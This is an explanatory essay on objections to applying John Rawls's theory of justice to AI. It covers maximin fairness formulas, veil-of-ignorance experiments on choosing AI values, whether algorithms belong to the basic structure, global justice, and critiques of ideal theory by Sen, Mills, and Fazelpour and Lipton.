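# Objections to applying Rawls's theory of justice to AI

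## What did Rawls propose, and how has it been applied to AI?

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) set out his theory of social justice, which he called justice as fairness, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and kept revising it up to *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). The theory holds that just principles are those that free and equal citizens would choose under fair conditions. Rawls intended it for institutions such as constitutions, property law and the economy. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used his ideas to measure bias in algorithms, choose values for AI systems and debate how societies should govern AI.

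### Justice as fairness

Rawls reaches his principles through a thought experiment called the original position, in which a group of people ("the parties") must settle, once and for all, the principles of justice for their own society. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they know the general facts of economics and psychology but not their own class, race, sex, talents or values. Nobody can rig the rules in their own favour, because nobody knows which rules would favour them. Each party wants to do as well as possible for the person they represent, so any fairness in the result comes from the set-up rather than from good intentions.

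The parties choose from a list of the major conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. One rival on the list is the principle of average utility (roughly, make the average person as well off as possible). Rawls (1999) discusses the reasoning behind this principle and its difficulties in *A Theory of Justice*, and he thought the parties would reject it. In his view, because they have no basis for estimating the odds and their whole lives are at stake, they should choose the option whose worst position is best, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, and predicted that people behind the veil would choose the highest overall return.

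According to Rawls, the parties choose two principles. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023), a paper on bias in algorithms, quotes his late wording of them. The first principle gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and of speech. The second permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. This requires not only a ban on discrimination but also that people with similar talent and drive have similar prospects, whatever family they were born into. The inequalities must also be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which Rawls calls the difference principle.

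Rawls gives basic liberties priority over the whole of the second principle, and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. A government therefore may not take away poor citizens' right to vote and compensate them with money, even if they would accept the deal.

To illustrate the difference principle, suppose that liberties and opportunities are secure and that a society can have one of three economies. In the first, everybody has 30 units. In the second, the poorest have 40 and the richest 100. In the third, the poorest have 35 and the richest 300. The difference principle favours the second economy because its poorest members have the most. It gives no weight to equality for its own sake or to the size of the total.

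Units of what, though? Rawls's answer is primary goods, the things any citizen is presumed to want whatever else they want: rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He chose them partly because a society can compare people's shares of such goods without first agreeing on what makes a life go well. (Amartya Sen and others object that the same share does much more for some people than for others.)

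These principles govern what Rawls calls the basic structure, a society's main institutions taken as one system. They do not cover how a person should divide a cake or how a university should rank its applicants. Rawls singled out the basic structure because it shapes people's prospects from birth, and because free individual transactions, even if each is fair, can add up over decades to inequality that threatens citizens' equal standing. He relied on institutions such as taxation and inheritance law to keep correcting for this and so maintain "background justice". *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about where the basic structure ends, and in particular about whether it includes private companies.

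Rawls makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is strict compliance, under which he works out principles for a society where nearly everyone obeys them and conditions are favourable. He called this ideal theory and thought it had to be done before anyone could say what to do about actual injustice. The second is that the society is closed, meaning that it is self-contained and that people enter it by birth and leave it by death. Rawls dealt with relations between societies separately, using different principles.

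### From the difference principle to a training rule

Machine-learning researchers have mostly taken up the concern for the worst-off. Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions miss. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over everybody in the data, so a model can score well while it serves a small group badly. Maximin fairness replaces the average with the worst case:

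$$h^{*}=\arg\min_{h\in H}\;\max_{g\in G}\;L_g(h)$$

Here $H$ is the set of models the developer could use, $G$ is the set of groups, and $L_g(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on group $g$. For each model, find the group with the largest loss. Then choose the model for which that largest loss is smallest. (Maximin turns into "minimise the maximum" because loss is a bad thing, where Rawls's parties were comparing good things.)

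Imagine a lender is choosing between two models, and 80% of its applicants are in group A and 20% in group B. Model 1 makes a wrong prediction for 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Model 2 is wrong for 12% of group A and 15% of group B. The overall error rate is 8% for Model 1 and 12.6% for Model 2, so ordinary training favours Model 1. Maximin fairness favours Model 2 because group B, which has the higher error rate under both models, has an error rate of 15% instead of 20%.

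Flavia Barsotti and Rüya Gökhan Koçer proposed a rule of this kind in 2022, under the name "MinMax fairness", as a Rawlsian solution to algorithmic bias. The rule is appealing because a developer can apply it by finding the cases with the largest errors, giving them more weight and retraining. Some versions don't require any record of the applicants' race or disability. A developer also gains nothing under the rule by making the better-served group worse off just to close a gap.

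Their verbal definition, as quoted by Buijsman, is that a model is fair if it does not make "more systematic errors for ..." than for the others. This definition requires equality between groups, which the formula does not ensure. If the example included a Model 3 that was wrong for 16% of A and 16% of B, Model 3 would satisfy the definition, unlike Model 2. The formula would still select Model 2, under which both groups do better. On this point, the formula is closer to Rawls than the definition is.

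Buijsman has two further objections to the definition, which also apply to the formula. Rawls cared about how well off people are in absolute terms, which an error rate does not measure. Rawls was also concerned with the worst-off in society as a whole, whereas the group that a credit model serves worst might be well-paid freelancers with irregular incomes. The formula would not show that they are well off.

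Buijsman's own proposal uses Rawls to choose among fairness metrics. Of the many such formulas, one compares how often groups get a favourable decision, and another compares how often they get one by mistake. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all realistic cases no model can satisfy all of them at once. Somebody therefore has to choose, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one metric over another. Buijsman bases the choice on the two halves of Rawls's second principle. Where a decision controls access to positions in society, as in hiring and education, fair equality of opportunity applies, and he recommends metrics that compare groups' success rates. Elsewhere the difference principle applies, and the developer should pick whatever leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute welfare. For lending, that means watching for approved loans that borrowers cannot repay, and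 for lung cancer diagnosis it probably means watching for missed cases.

Buijsman uses a mortgage experiment by Zou and Khern-am-nuai as an example. Retraining a model with a fairness technique cut the gap in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.46%, and raised the number of approved black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. It also raised the overall rate of mistaken approvals by 362%. Buijsman thinks it plausible that black applicants ended up worse off because so many of them would default, though this can't be determined from the figures. If so, the retrained model is unjust under the difference principle, even though it looks fair when judged by approval rates.

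This use of Rawls is much more careful than the formula, but it requires estimates of long-run welfare that, as Buijsman admits, developers seldom have. It also requires a justification for applying principles about society's institutions to a single bank's software. Buijsman grants that Rawls had the larger scope in mind, but replies that a society cannot live by these principles if only its government follows them.

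### Choosing values from behind a veil

A second group of researchers used Rawls's procedure without assuming what the result would be. If people disagree about which values an AI system should follow, perhaps they could choose without knowing how the choice will affect them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Most of the team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

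Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for a small cash bonus. The fields ranged from dense to sparse, so some players had a much better position than others. An AI assistant could help, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. One principle was to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with dense fields. The other was to help the players who started out most disadvantaged. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they learned which field was theirs, while the control group chose after learning it.

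The researchers then randomly assigned everyone a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The interesting answers are from those who had gained from their principle the first time and would now lose by it.

| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off | Did the veil make people stick to a choice that now cost them? |
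|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 times higher | Yes |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 times higher | Yes |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times higher | Yes |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times higher | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Bare labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | No significant difference |

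The large figure in the first study is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6), and the two big studies are more reliable. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice when it worked against them, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, the veil did not raise the share who kept their choice, which was 29% with the veil and 33% without.

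The effect is real, but it depends on the wording. When Weidinger and colleagues removed the verbal descriptions and left only charts of who would get what, the veil no longer made a detectable difference to the choice. The company's announcement, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), describes the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the fifth comparison doesn't support that.

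How much of this is Rawls? Less than the name suggests. The veil in the game hid one fact, the density of a field, and participants still knew their sex, their politics and their values. At stake was a bonus of at most £1.50 in the first study, not a whole life. There were two options, neither of which mentioned liberty or opportunity, and a popular compromise from earlier experiments (guarantee everyone a minimum, then maximise) was not on offer. The participants' reasons differ from those of Rawls's parties too. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining themselves accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5%. Rawls's parties are supposed to be looking after their own interests. (People gave these explanations after the round, so some of them may be justifications rather than causes.)

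The follow-up question is a similarly thin version of what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. Standing by a choice once falls short of that. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude can reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium" about its core values, which makes the AI system the one reflecting rather than the citizens who have to live with it.

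The experiments show only that hiding people's positions can make them choose more impartially about an AI system, and that they can stand by that choice after learning their positions. This is useful, but Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence cannot settle which principles are right. All their participants lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers also told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that the larger question of how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing values "is still left open".

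### What a critic might be criticising

In the most ambitious application, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that AI now helps run institutions such as the courts and the police, and so has become part of the basic structure to which Rawls's principles apply.

Objections to applying Rawls to AI have different targets. Some critics think Rawls was wrong about justice, for example because primary goods are a poor measure of advantage, or because a theory of a just society is little help in an unjust one. If they are right, even a careful application of Rawls repeats the mistake. A critic can also accept the theory for constitutions and tax systems but deny that it extends to AI, arguing that a credit model, or the company that owns it, is not the kind of institution Rawls had in mind.

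The maximin fairness formula keeps only one clause of Rawls's second principle, the difference principle, and drops the liberties and opportunities he ranked above it. It also measures error rates instead of people's prospects over a whole life, so a critic can reject the formula on any of these grounds and still accept Rawls's theory.

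## Do Rawls's principles govern AI systems, and whose society do they cover?

Anyone who applies Rawls's principles to software needs to explain why the principles apply to it. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) gives the most developed explanation. Some critics doubt that the principles apply to something as small as a single algorithm. Others doubt that the principles can be limited to one country when the technology operates across borders.

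### How AI might enter the basic structure

Rawls said little about technology. Gabriel counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice*, and the parties in the original position do not know their society's level of technology.

Gabriel first redescribes the basic structure as consisting of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology act on each other until a stable practice emerges. A risk-assessment tool, for example, changes the court that adopts it, because judges decide differently once they have a score in front of them.

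He then argues that AI increasingly shapes these practices. Algorithms help decide who gets bail or parole, who qualifies for welfare or public housing, who can borrow, and who sees which job advertisement. They can also change what they measure. In an example Gabriel takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, an engineer's study of a bridge doesn't change the bridge, but a lender who labels someone a risk and charges more for the loan makes that person more likely to default.

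Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice, and thinks AI now meets both. The first is the need to maintain background justice, which free transactions can erode over time. Credit and insurance models are now central to this process because they use a person's past choices to make predictions that limit that person's later choices. The second ground is a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Systems that help decide whose food subsidy ends or how much healthcare someone receives clearly have this effect.

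An organisation that deploys AI in these settings would then have to justify it publicly, on grounds beyond its own private goals, test the system beforehand, and explain its performance in non-technical terms. Designers would have to ask whether another design would do more for the worst-off. Gabriel does not think a government can meet this demand by letting firms build what they like and redistributing the profits later, partly because cash transfers cannot make up for every loss of social standing and self-respect.

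Gabriel is more hesitant about AI outside the major institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems influence what people believe and want, so they probably have profound effects, but it is less clear that background justice depends on them. He calls the attempt to extend the principles to such systems "somewhat inconclusive" and makes weaker claims instead. Rawls did not count the media as part of the basic structure, yet he held that a just society must organise them so that citizens' political liberties keep their fair value. Gabriel says that AI outside the basic structure must similarly at least be compatible with just institutions. He adds that citizens should have a say over any technology with a great enough impact.

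Even if a parole algorithm, one of the core cases, belongs to a practice that justice governs, it doesn't follow that the algorithm must satisfy the difference principle by itself. A tax system as a whole has to serve the least advantaged, but we don't expect a single tax, such as the duty on beer, to do so alone. Gabriel's wording is ambiguous on this point. He asks what a system does for the least advantaged "member of that system", and shortly afterwards what it does to the most disadvantaged "member of society", who may be a different person.

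### Cohen's dilemma

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged Rawls on the limits of the basic structure in "Where the Action Is" (1997), using pay as his example. The difference principle allows a surgeon to earn far more than a cleaner if the high salary leads the surgeon to do work that benefits the worst-off. Cohen asked why a surgeon who sincerely believed in the principle would need the extra money. Rawls's defenders usually say that the principle governs institutions, not the choices people make within them. Cohen replied that this depends on what counts as an institution, and that neither available answer helps Rawls.

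If the basic structure is defined by its profound effects on people's lives, it includes much more than institutions, because family habits, social expectations and the pay that talented people hold out for all have such effects. Defining it by legal coercion instead would exclude the family's internal life and these pay demands, but that limit looks arbitrary, since Rawls singled out the basic structure mainly because of its effects.

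The dilemma carries over to Gabriel's examples, which sort roughly as follows.

| System | Profound effects on life chances? | Backed by legal coercion? | Does background justice depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole risk score | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |
| Welfare eligibility software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit score that most lenders share | Yes | No | Yes |
| One small lender's own model | Rarely | No | Hardly |
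| Video recommendations | Probably | No | Unclear |

If Rawls's principles apply to whatever affects people's lives, they cover nearly everything on the list, along with much that has nothing to do with AI, such as a teacher's low expectations or a friend's tip about a job. Limiting them to coercion would exclude credit, insurance and job advertising, which are among Gabriel's central cases.

Rawls's defenders have tried to show that limiting his principles to coercive institutions is not arbitrary. An essay on Cohen in New Left Review argues that people can defy the moral views of those around them but cannot escape their society's basic political and economic arrangements. The political theorist Valentini offers a related reason. On a Rawlsian approach, she says, distributive principles serve to secure the conditions for people to lead autonomous lives. If that is their purpose, coercion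 is an obvious thing for them to regulate, because it restricts people's freedom.

Whether people can escape a system is a more useful test for AI than whether it coerces them in the strict sense. A rejected borrower is legally free to try another bank, but that freedom helps very little if every bank buys the same score. By this test, the principles would cover a shared credit score but not one small lender's model.

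Gabriel's appeal to background justice gives a similar result, so it is the better of his two grounds. It also explains why Rawls assigned the task to institutions, because individuals who make fair deals cannot see the combined effect of millions of such deals, let alone correct it. Cohen could reply that the pay people demand also has a combined effect, so the dilemma remains. But the argument now supports a narrower conclusion than Gabriel's, that the principles apply to AI systems that are large, widely shared or hard to avoid.

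### One system at a time

Rawls called the difference principle "a macro, not a micro principle", and part of his case for it depended on that scale. He thought maximin was reasonable when three conditions held: the parties have no good estimate of the probabilities, they have little need for more than the minimum maximin secures, and the alternatives include outcomes they could not accept. He denied that maximin was a good general rule for choices under uncertainty.

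Critics of Rawlsian machine learning have compared these conditions with the decisions software engineers make, and most of those decisions don't seem to fit. A national AI law or an international treaty comes closest, because it may be hard to reverse and nobody knows the odds of disaster. Even there, the potential benefits are large, so the condition about having little to gain probably fails. A film recommender fits least, because viewers can switch off a bad film and a system that suggested only safe choices would be worse. In hospitals and courts, the stakes justify caution, though not necessarily the extreme caution of maximin.

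The veil of ignorance also hides information that a developer needs. Rawls's parties do not know the probabilities, but a developer who trades one kind of error against another is choosing them. Without that knowledge, the developer could not distinguish a claims checker that wrongly refuses a hundred people for every one it wrongly pays from a checker with the opposite record. Rawls let people gradually learn more facts in later stages, which run from writing a constitution to applying rules in particular cases. Decisions about a single algorithm seem to belong in those stages rather than in the original position.

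Maximin can also lead to absurd conclusions when applied to individual outcomes. Imagine that members of a mutual insurer each pay £100 to cover a possible loss of £10,000, and that the insurer's software refuses a few valid claims. A member whose claim is refused loses £10,100 in total, whereas without insurance nobody would lose more than £10,000. A rule based only on the worst outcome would therefore abolish insurance. Rawls avoids this result because he compares the prospects of social groups rather than the outcomes of individuals. The maximin formula also avoids it, unless someone defines "people with wrongly refused claims" as a group.

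But groups do not solve every problem. Suppose two AI systems affect the same three people, A, B and C, and that the benefits can be added together, as income can. Each system can follow policy P, which gives everyone 2, or policy Q, which gives A, B and C (1, 6, 6) in the first system and (6, 1, 6) in the second. A developer who applies maximin to either system alone chooses P, because the worst-off person gets 2 under P and 1 under Q. But if both systems follow P, each person gets a total of 4, whereas if both follow Q, A and B each get 7 and C gets 12.

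| First system | Second system | A's total | B's total | C's total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | P | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| P | Q | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Q | Q | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

If each developer carefully applies maximin to its own system, everybody ends up with 4, when the worst-off person could have had 7. One developer can't fix this alone by considering the totals, because changing only one system to Q lowers the worst-off person's total from 4 to 3. Both developers have to switch together, or somebody with authority over both has to make them switch. This is a good reason to apply the difference principle through law and economic policy instead of through each system's training rule.

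The example depends on different people losing in each system. If A lost in both, choosing Q twice would give (2, 12, 12), and P would be the right choice. Real losses often fall on the same people. Gabriel cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that poor people give up more data when they claim public benefits and that agencies then use the data to single them out for suspicion. The example also assumes that a gain in one system can make up for a loss in another, but a cheap loan does not make up for a wrongful arrest. So applying maximin to each system might be a sensible precaution where losses fall repeatedly on one group, but the difference principle doesn't require it.

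Some harms also arise between systems rather than inside any one of them. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson, 2023) describes two Amazon booksellers whose pricing algorithms each set a multiple of the other's price, which in 2011 pushed a book on developmental biology above $20 million. More seriously, pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. All customers would then pay too much, so a metric that compares groups might not detect the harm. Michelson considers it an open question whether principles for the basic structure can justify fairness metrics for local problems. He proposes that developers identify the area of social life they are dealing with, list the harms that could occur there, and only then choose a metric.

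Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, are more optimistic. They accept that Rawls had the institutions of a liberal democracy in mind but hold that his ideas apply "beyond this initial scope". They don't argue for this, though their method suggests an argument. They ask what purpose a concept such as fairness serves in a given setting, choose the account of fairness that best serves it, and derive the metric from that account. On this approach, a bank can use Rawls's theory to choose a fairness metric for its loans even if it isn't part of the basic structure.

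This is a reasonable way to choose a metric, and it involves a weaker claim than Gabriel's. It adopts Rawls's concern for the worst-off without the argument from the original position meant to establish it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that Buijsman's earlier work does not fully defend the choice of Rawls, and that helping the least advantaged also takes social welfare programmes. In the two-system example, a bank can track its own effects accurately and still miss the combination of policies that would help most.

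### Beyond the closed society

Which people the principles cover is a separate question from which systems they cover. Rawls worked out his theory for a society he provisionally treated as a "closed system isolated from other societies". Samuel Freeman, in his chapter on *The Law of Peoples*, compares this to economists who assume perfect competition to study prices. They know the assumption is false, and they relax it once they understand the simple case.

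Rawls relaxed his assumption of a closed society in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), using a second original position. The parties represent peoples instead of individuals and choose principles for relations between societies. Well-ordered societies have a duty to assist "burdened" ones, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become well-ordered. The parties do not choose a global difference principle.

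The duty has a target and ends when a society reaches it. Rawls thought that a society needs decent institutions more than riches, and that its political culture matters more than its natural resources. He contrasted resource-poor Japan, which has done well, with resource-rich Argentina, which has had serious difficulties. He also objected that most global distributive principles set no point at which aid may stop. In his example, two peoples start out equally wealthy, but one chooses to industrialise while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. In Drew's summary of the argument, it seems wrong to tax the richer people indefinitely to benefit the poorer one when both chose freely.

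Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think Rawls should have extended his egalitarian principles beyond the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* reports that many commentators found it inconsistent to condemn inherited privilege within a state but tolerate it between states, since people choose neither their parents' class nor their country of birth. Beitz also rejects the comparison between peoples and individuals, because a child born in the less industrial country had no say in its choice of leisure. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge objects that the global order denies equally talented people equal chances and does not work to the greatest benefit of the world's worst-off. In later work, he calls it a serious error to discuss obligations to the distant poor mainly in terms of donations and assistance, arguing that global economic institutions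 help to keep poor countries poor. If so, rich countries are contributing to that poverty, not just failing to relieve it.

In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that demands for economic equality stop at the border, because they arise when a state forces rules on its citizens and claims to act in their name, and no global body does this. Freeman likewise stresses that people have no choice about obeying their own society's rules, whereas dealings between societies normally rest on voluntary agreements. He adds that without society people would lack property, language and even developed powers of reason, while without foreign trade they would only be poorer. This shows that membership in a society matters more than trade does, but trade could still create some claims to a fair share.

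AI makes it harder to limit Rawls's principles to a single society, because the people who own it, build it and live with its effects are often in different countries. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines label data for them, and people almost everywhere use the results. Nagel and Freeman could accept all this and still deny that a global difference principle follows, because a company that contracts with a data worker in Nairobi does not make law in Kenya's name. Both could still object to abusive conditions on other grounds, such as human rights.

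The duty of assistance might also cover training regulators or helping a state run its own welfare system, since Rawls includes know-how and technology among the things that burdened societies often lack. But once two countries are well-ordered, the duty gives neither a claim on the other's profits from AI, however large they are. Beitz and Pogge would ask whether different rules on trade, patents and labour could leave the world's poorest people better off. Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, takes a position between theirs and Rawls's. He keeps a target at which the duty ends, but sets it higher than Rawls did.

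Gabriel's argument makes it harder to side with Nagel and Freeman in limiting Rawls's principles to a single state. If profound effects bring an AI system under principles of justice, they do so wherever the affected people live. Appealing to background justice also extends the principles across borders, since the effects of free transactions accumulate there too. Gabriel's account of background justice draws on a paper by Miriam Ronzoni about whether the global order is a case of background injustice. Basing the principles on coercion would keep them within one state, but it would also exclude much of the private AI that Gabriel wants to include. A Rawlsian who wants both to keep the principles within one state and to apply them to that private AI needs a further argument.

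Developers face a practical version of the same problem when they decide whose interests to count. Rawls never had to draw up a list, because his theory covered every member of the society. A tool that predicts reoffending most obviously affects the defendants it scores, but its mistakes can also harm possible victims of crime and taxpayers who fund unnecessary prison places. For a language model, the list might also include the people who labelled its data and the speakers of languages it handles badly.

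The maximin formula can only pick out the worst result among the groups the developer includes. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 6% of words wrong for young city-dwellers, 9% for older ones and 35% for rural speakers, but the company tests it only on its current users, nearly all of whom live in cities. The worst measured error rate is 9%, so the company works on reducing it. Rural speakers find the product useless and don't use it, so they are missing from the next test as well. Something similar happened in Denmark, where the best publicly available speech recogniser in 2022 came from a company that had collected recordings from people aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities.

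Some critics blame Rawls for this because the difference principle allows gaps between groups as long as the worst-off gain. They would require equal performance instead. But a test for equality among current users would also leave out the rural speakers. Rawls's principle would include them because it covers every member of society, though it would not include a Danish speaker living abroad.

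## Can a theory of a just society guide decisions about AI in an unjust one?

Rawls's ideal theory sets out principles for a society where nearly everyone obeys them, and no AI system operates in such a society. Lenders, courts and employers train models on records of how people have treated each other, which include much discrimination. Rawls expected ideal theory to guide non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and non-compliance. Some critics doubt that ideal theory gives any guidance, and others think it makes injustice harder to see.

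### Sen and the highest mountain

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), calls Rawls's approach "transcendental" because it looks for social arrangements that nobody could make more just. Sen argues that a picture of perfect justice is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between real policies. Learning that the Mona Lisa is the best painting in the world doesn't help you choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. The campaigners who ended slavery only had to recognise that it was intolerable, and they did so without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like.

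Sen thinks we can't rank the options by how close they come to the ideal, partly because they differ in several respects at once and somebody has to decide how much each respect matters. Resemblance to the ideal is also a poor guide to value. Someone who likes red wine best might still choose a glass of white over a blend of the two, although the blend is more like red.

Sen adds that knowing Everest is the highest mountain does not help us compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. A review in La Vie des idées suggests the reply that everybody already agrees on how to measure height, but a theory of justice has to supply its own measure. Rawls supplies one in the difference principle, which ranks any set of economies by how their poorest members fare, even if none of the economies is perfect. His priority rules also rank injustices by urgency, putting a denial of basic liberties ahead of an unfair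 distribution of income. Sen grants that some arguments from theories like Rawls's carry over to comparisons, but he treats this as incidental. Valentini replies that most of Sen's criticisms either misrepresent the Rawlsian approach or matter little, and she seems to be right about the ranking of real options.

The philosopher A. John Simmons defends ideal theory differently in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He thinks non-ideal theory is about reaching a just society over time, not only about choosing the better of two next steps. Similarly, a climber trying to reach the summit has to know where it is before choosing between two nearby peaks, because the higher one may be a dead end.

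If a government made the software that scores defendants for bail more accurate, it would help some defendants now, but it might also entrench a system of pre-trial detention that a just society would not have. Whether the change counts as progress depends partly on the long-term goal. Simmons's argument is strongest for choices like this, which are hard to reverse. It is weaker when police arrest someone because of a false face match, since hardly any route to a just society requires such arrests to continue.

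### Mills and the veil over race

Even if Rawls's principles can rank real options, they may be the wrong principles for a society with a history of racism. The philosopher Charles Mills made this objection in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005). He accepted that every theory leaves things out, but he objected that ideal theorists leave out oppression in particular. They start from free and equal people in well-functioning institutions and say little about how actual societies differ. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) quotes his description of this as "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Mills thought the habit suited privileged people, whose lives come closest to the ideal and who are therefore least likely to notice what is missing.

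A defender can repeat Freeman's point that economists also start from a simplified model, perfect competition. This is fair, but economists learn from that model partly by studying how real markets depart from it. Mills complained that philosophers had seldom done the equivalent work on race.

Mills had already offered a different starting point in *The Racial Contract* (1997). Social contract theorists imagine society as an agreement among equals, but Mills argued that the contract that actually shaped the modern world was an agreement among white people to subordinate everyone else and take their land and labour. They carried out this agreement through conquest, slavery and colonial rule rather than by all signing a document, and upheld it through law, custom and a habit of not noticing it. If Mills is right, racism was one of the founding terms of the societies this contract shaped, not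 a departure from those terms.

A veil that hides the parties' own race prevents them from favouring it, but the assumption of strict compliance causes a problem. The parties are choosing principles for a society where nearly everyone will act justly, so they have no reason to include principles for repairing the effects of past racism. Someone who applies their choice to a country with such a past may conclude that its policies should ignore race. In "Racial Liberalism" (2008), Mills gave the example of the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision against school districts in Seattle and Louisville that had used race in assigning pupils in order to keep their schools diverse.

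The veil of ignorance doesn't itself require colour-blind policies. The people choosing the rules don't know their own race, but they could still choose a rule that takes race into account. So a developer who deletes race from a set of loan applications is not applying the veil, because the deletion hides the race of the applicants rather than that of the people choosing the rules.

Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who works on race and poverty, thinks Rawls's existing principles, especially fair equality of opportunity, can do much of what Mills wants. Black Americans inherit many of the effects of past racism through poorer schools and neighbourhoods and lower family wealth. A society that met the principle of fair equality of opportunity would have to ban present discrimination and stop these inherited disadvantages from limiting Black Americans' prospects.

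Mills answered Shelby in "Retrieving Rawls for Racial Justice?" (2013). He argued that Rawls designed the principle for a society without a racist past, so it does not explain how "to rectify [racial] injustices that have already occurred" (quoted in Silva 2025, *Justice and AI Fairness*). Giving two children equal prospects from now on doesn't return what somebody took from one child's grandparents. Mills seems right that equal opportunity differs from repair. But decisions about jobs, loans and bail mostly affect people's present prospects, and Shelby's use of Rawls offers a lot of guidance for such decisions.

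Mills also continued to use contract theory. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Carole Pateman, and in later work, he kept the veil but changed what the parties know. They know that their society has a history of white domination and that they may be among its victims once the veil lifts. Mills argued that they would choose corrective principles out of self-interest, and he eventually proposed three: ending racially unequal citizenship, ending racial exploitation and ending racial disrespect.

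This revision also points to a limit of the tree-harvesting experiments by Weidinger and colleagues. None of the sparse fields resulted from another player taking the trees, so participants behind the veil of ignorance had no past wrong to consider.

Another worry is that people who set their identity aside also set aside what it has taught them. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might instead reach impartiality by combining the many identities represented in its training text. In the abstract, Neuman promises data comparing the judgments of humans and models, but the paper only proposes tests.

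### Two firms with the same gap

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most researchers on algorithmic fairness do ideal theory on a small scale. These researchers imagine a fair outcome, usually some form of equality between groups, write a formula for how far a model is from it, and adjust the model to reduce that distance. Fazelpour and Lipton think this approach misses or distorts injustices, leads to misguided remedies, and leaves open who should act.

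Imagine two firms that each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Each has 90 places and hires 60 people from A and 30 from B. At one firm, biased reviewers turn down half of the qualified applicants from B. The other firm hires every qualified applicant, but fewer people from B are qualified because they went to worse schools.

| | Firm with biased reviewers | Firm affected by unequal schooling |
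|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate, A and B | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% |
| Qualified applicants, A and B | 60 and 60 | 60 and 30 |
| Share of qualified applicants hired, A and B | 100% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Main remedy | Change how the firm reviews applicants | Improve schools and training |
| Mainly responsible | The firm | Government and education authorities |

For hiring, Buijsman recommends a metric that compares hiring rates, which shows a gap of 30 percentage points at both firms. If both closed the gap by hiring 45 people from each group, the firm with biased reviewers would do about what unbiased reviewers would have done. The other firm would have to reject 15 qualified people from A and hire 15 from B who lack the necessary training, and the schools would be no better. It might still have good reasons to recruit and train more people from B, but the size of the gap doesn't show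 whether it does.

Comparing hiring rates among qualified applicants is better, because that metric shows a problem only where the reviewers are biased. But if the only record of who is qualified is the reviewers' own scores, the biased firm's data will list just 30 qualified applicants from B, all of whom it hired, and the gap will disappear from the figures. An investigator has to find out how the firm produced its data before relying on either metric.

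Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem of responsibility to the assumption of strict compliance. In Rawls's just society, schools meet their obligations, so nobody has to ask what an employer owes to people whom the schools have failed. Rawls would condemn the situation at both firms, since fair equality of opportunity rules out the discrimination and the unequal schooling. That gives legislators a reason to improve the schools, but it doesn't settle how much an employer should do in the meantime. So this objection applies to Rawls's ideal theory as well as to fairness metrics.

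Their other objections are mainly about the metrics. A judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering their cases treats all groups equally, so comparing groups' parole rates would reveal nothing wrong. A metric that requires equal representation also counts two very different gaps in American higher education as the same kind of violation. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, whereas the gap between white and black students is a result of discrimination.

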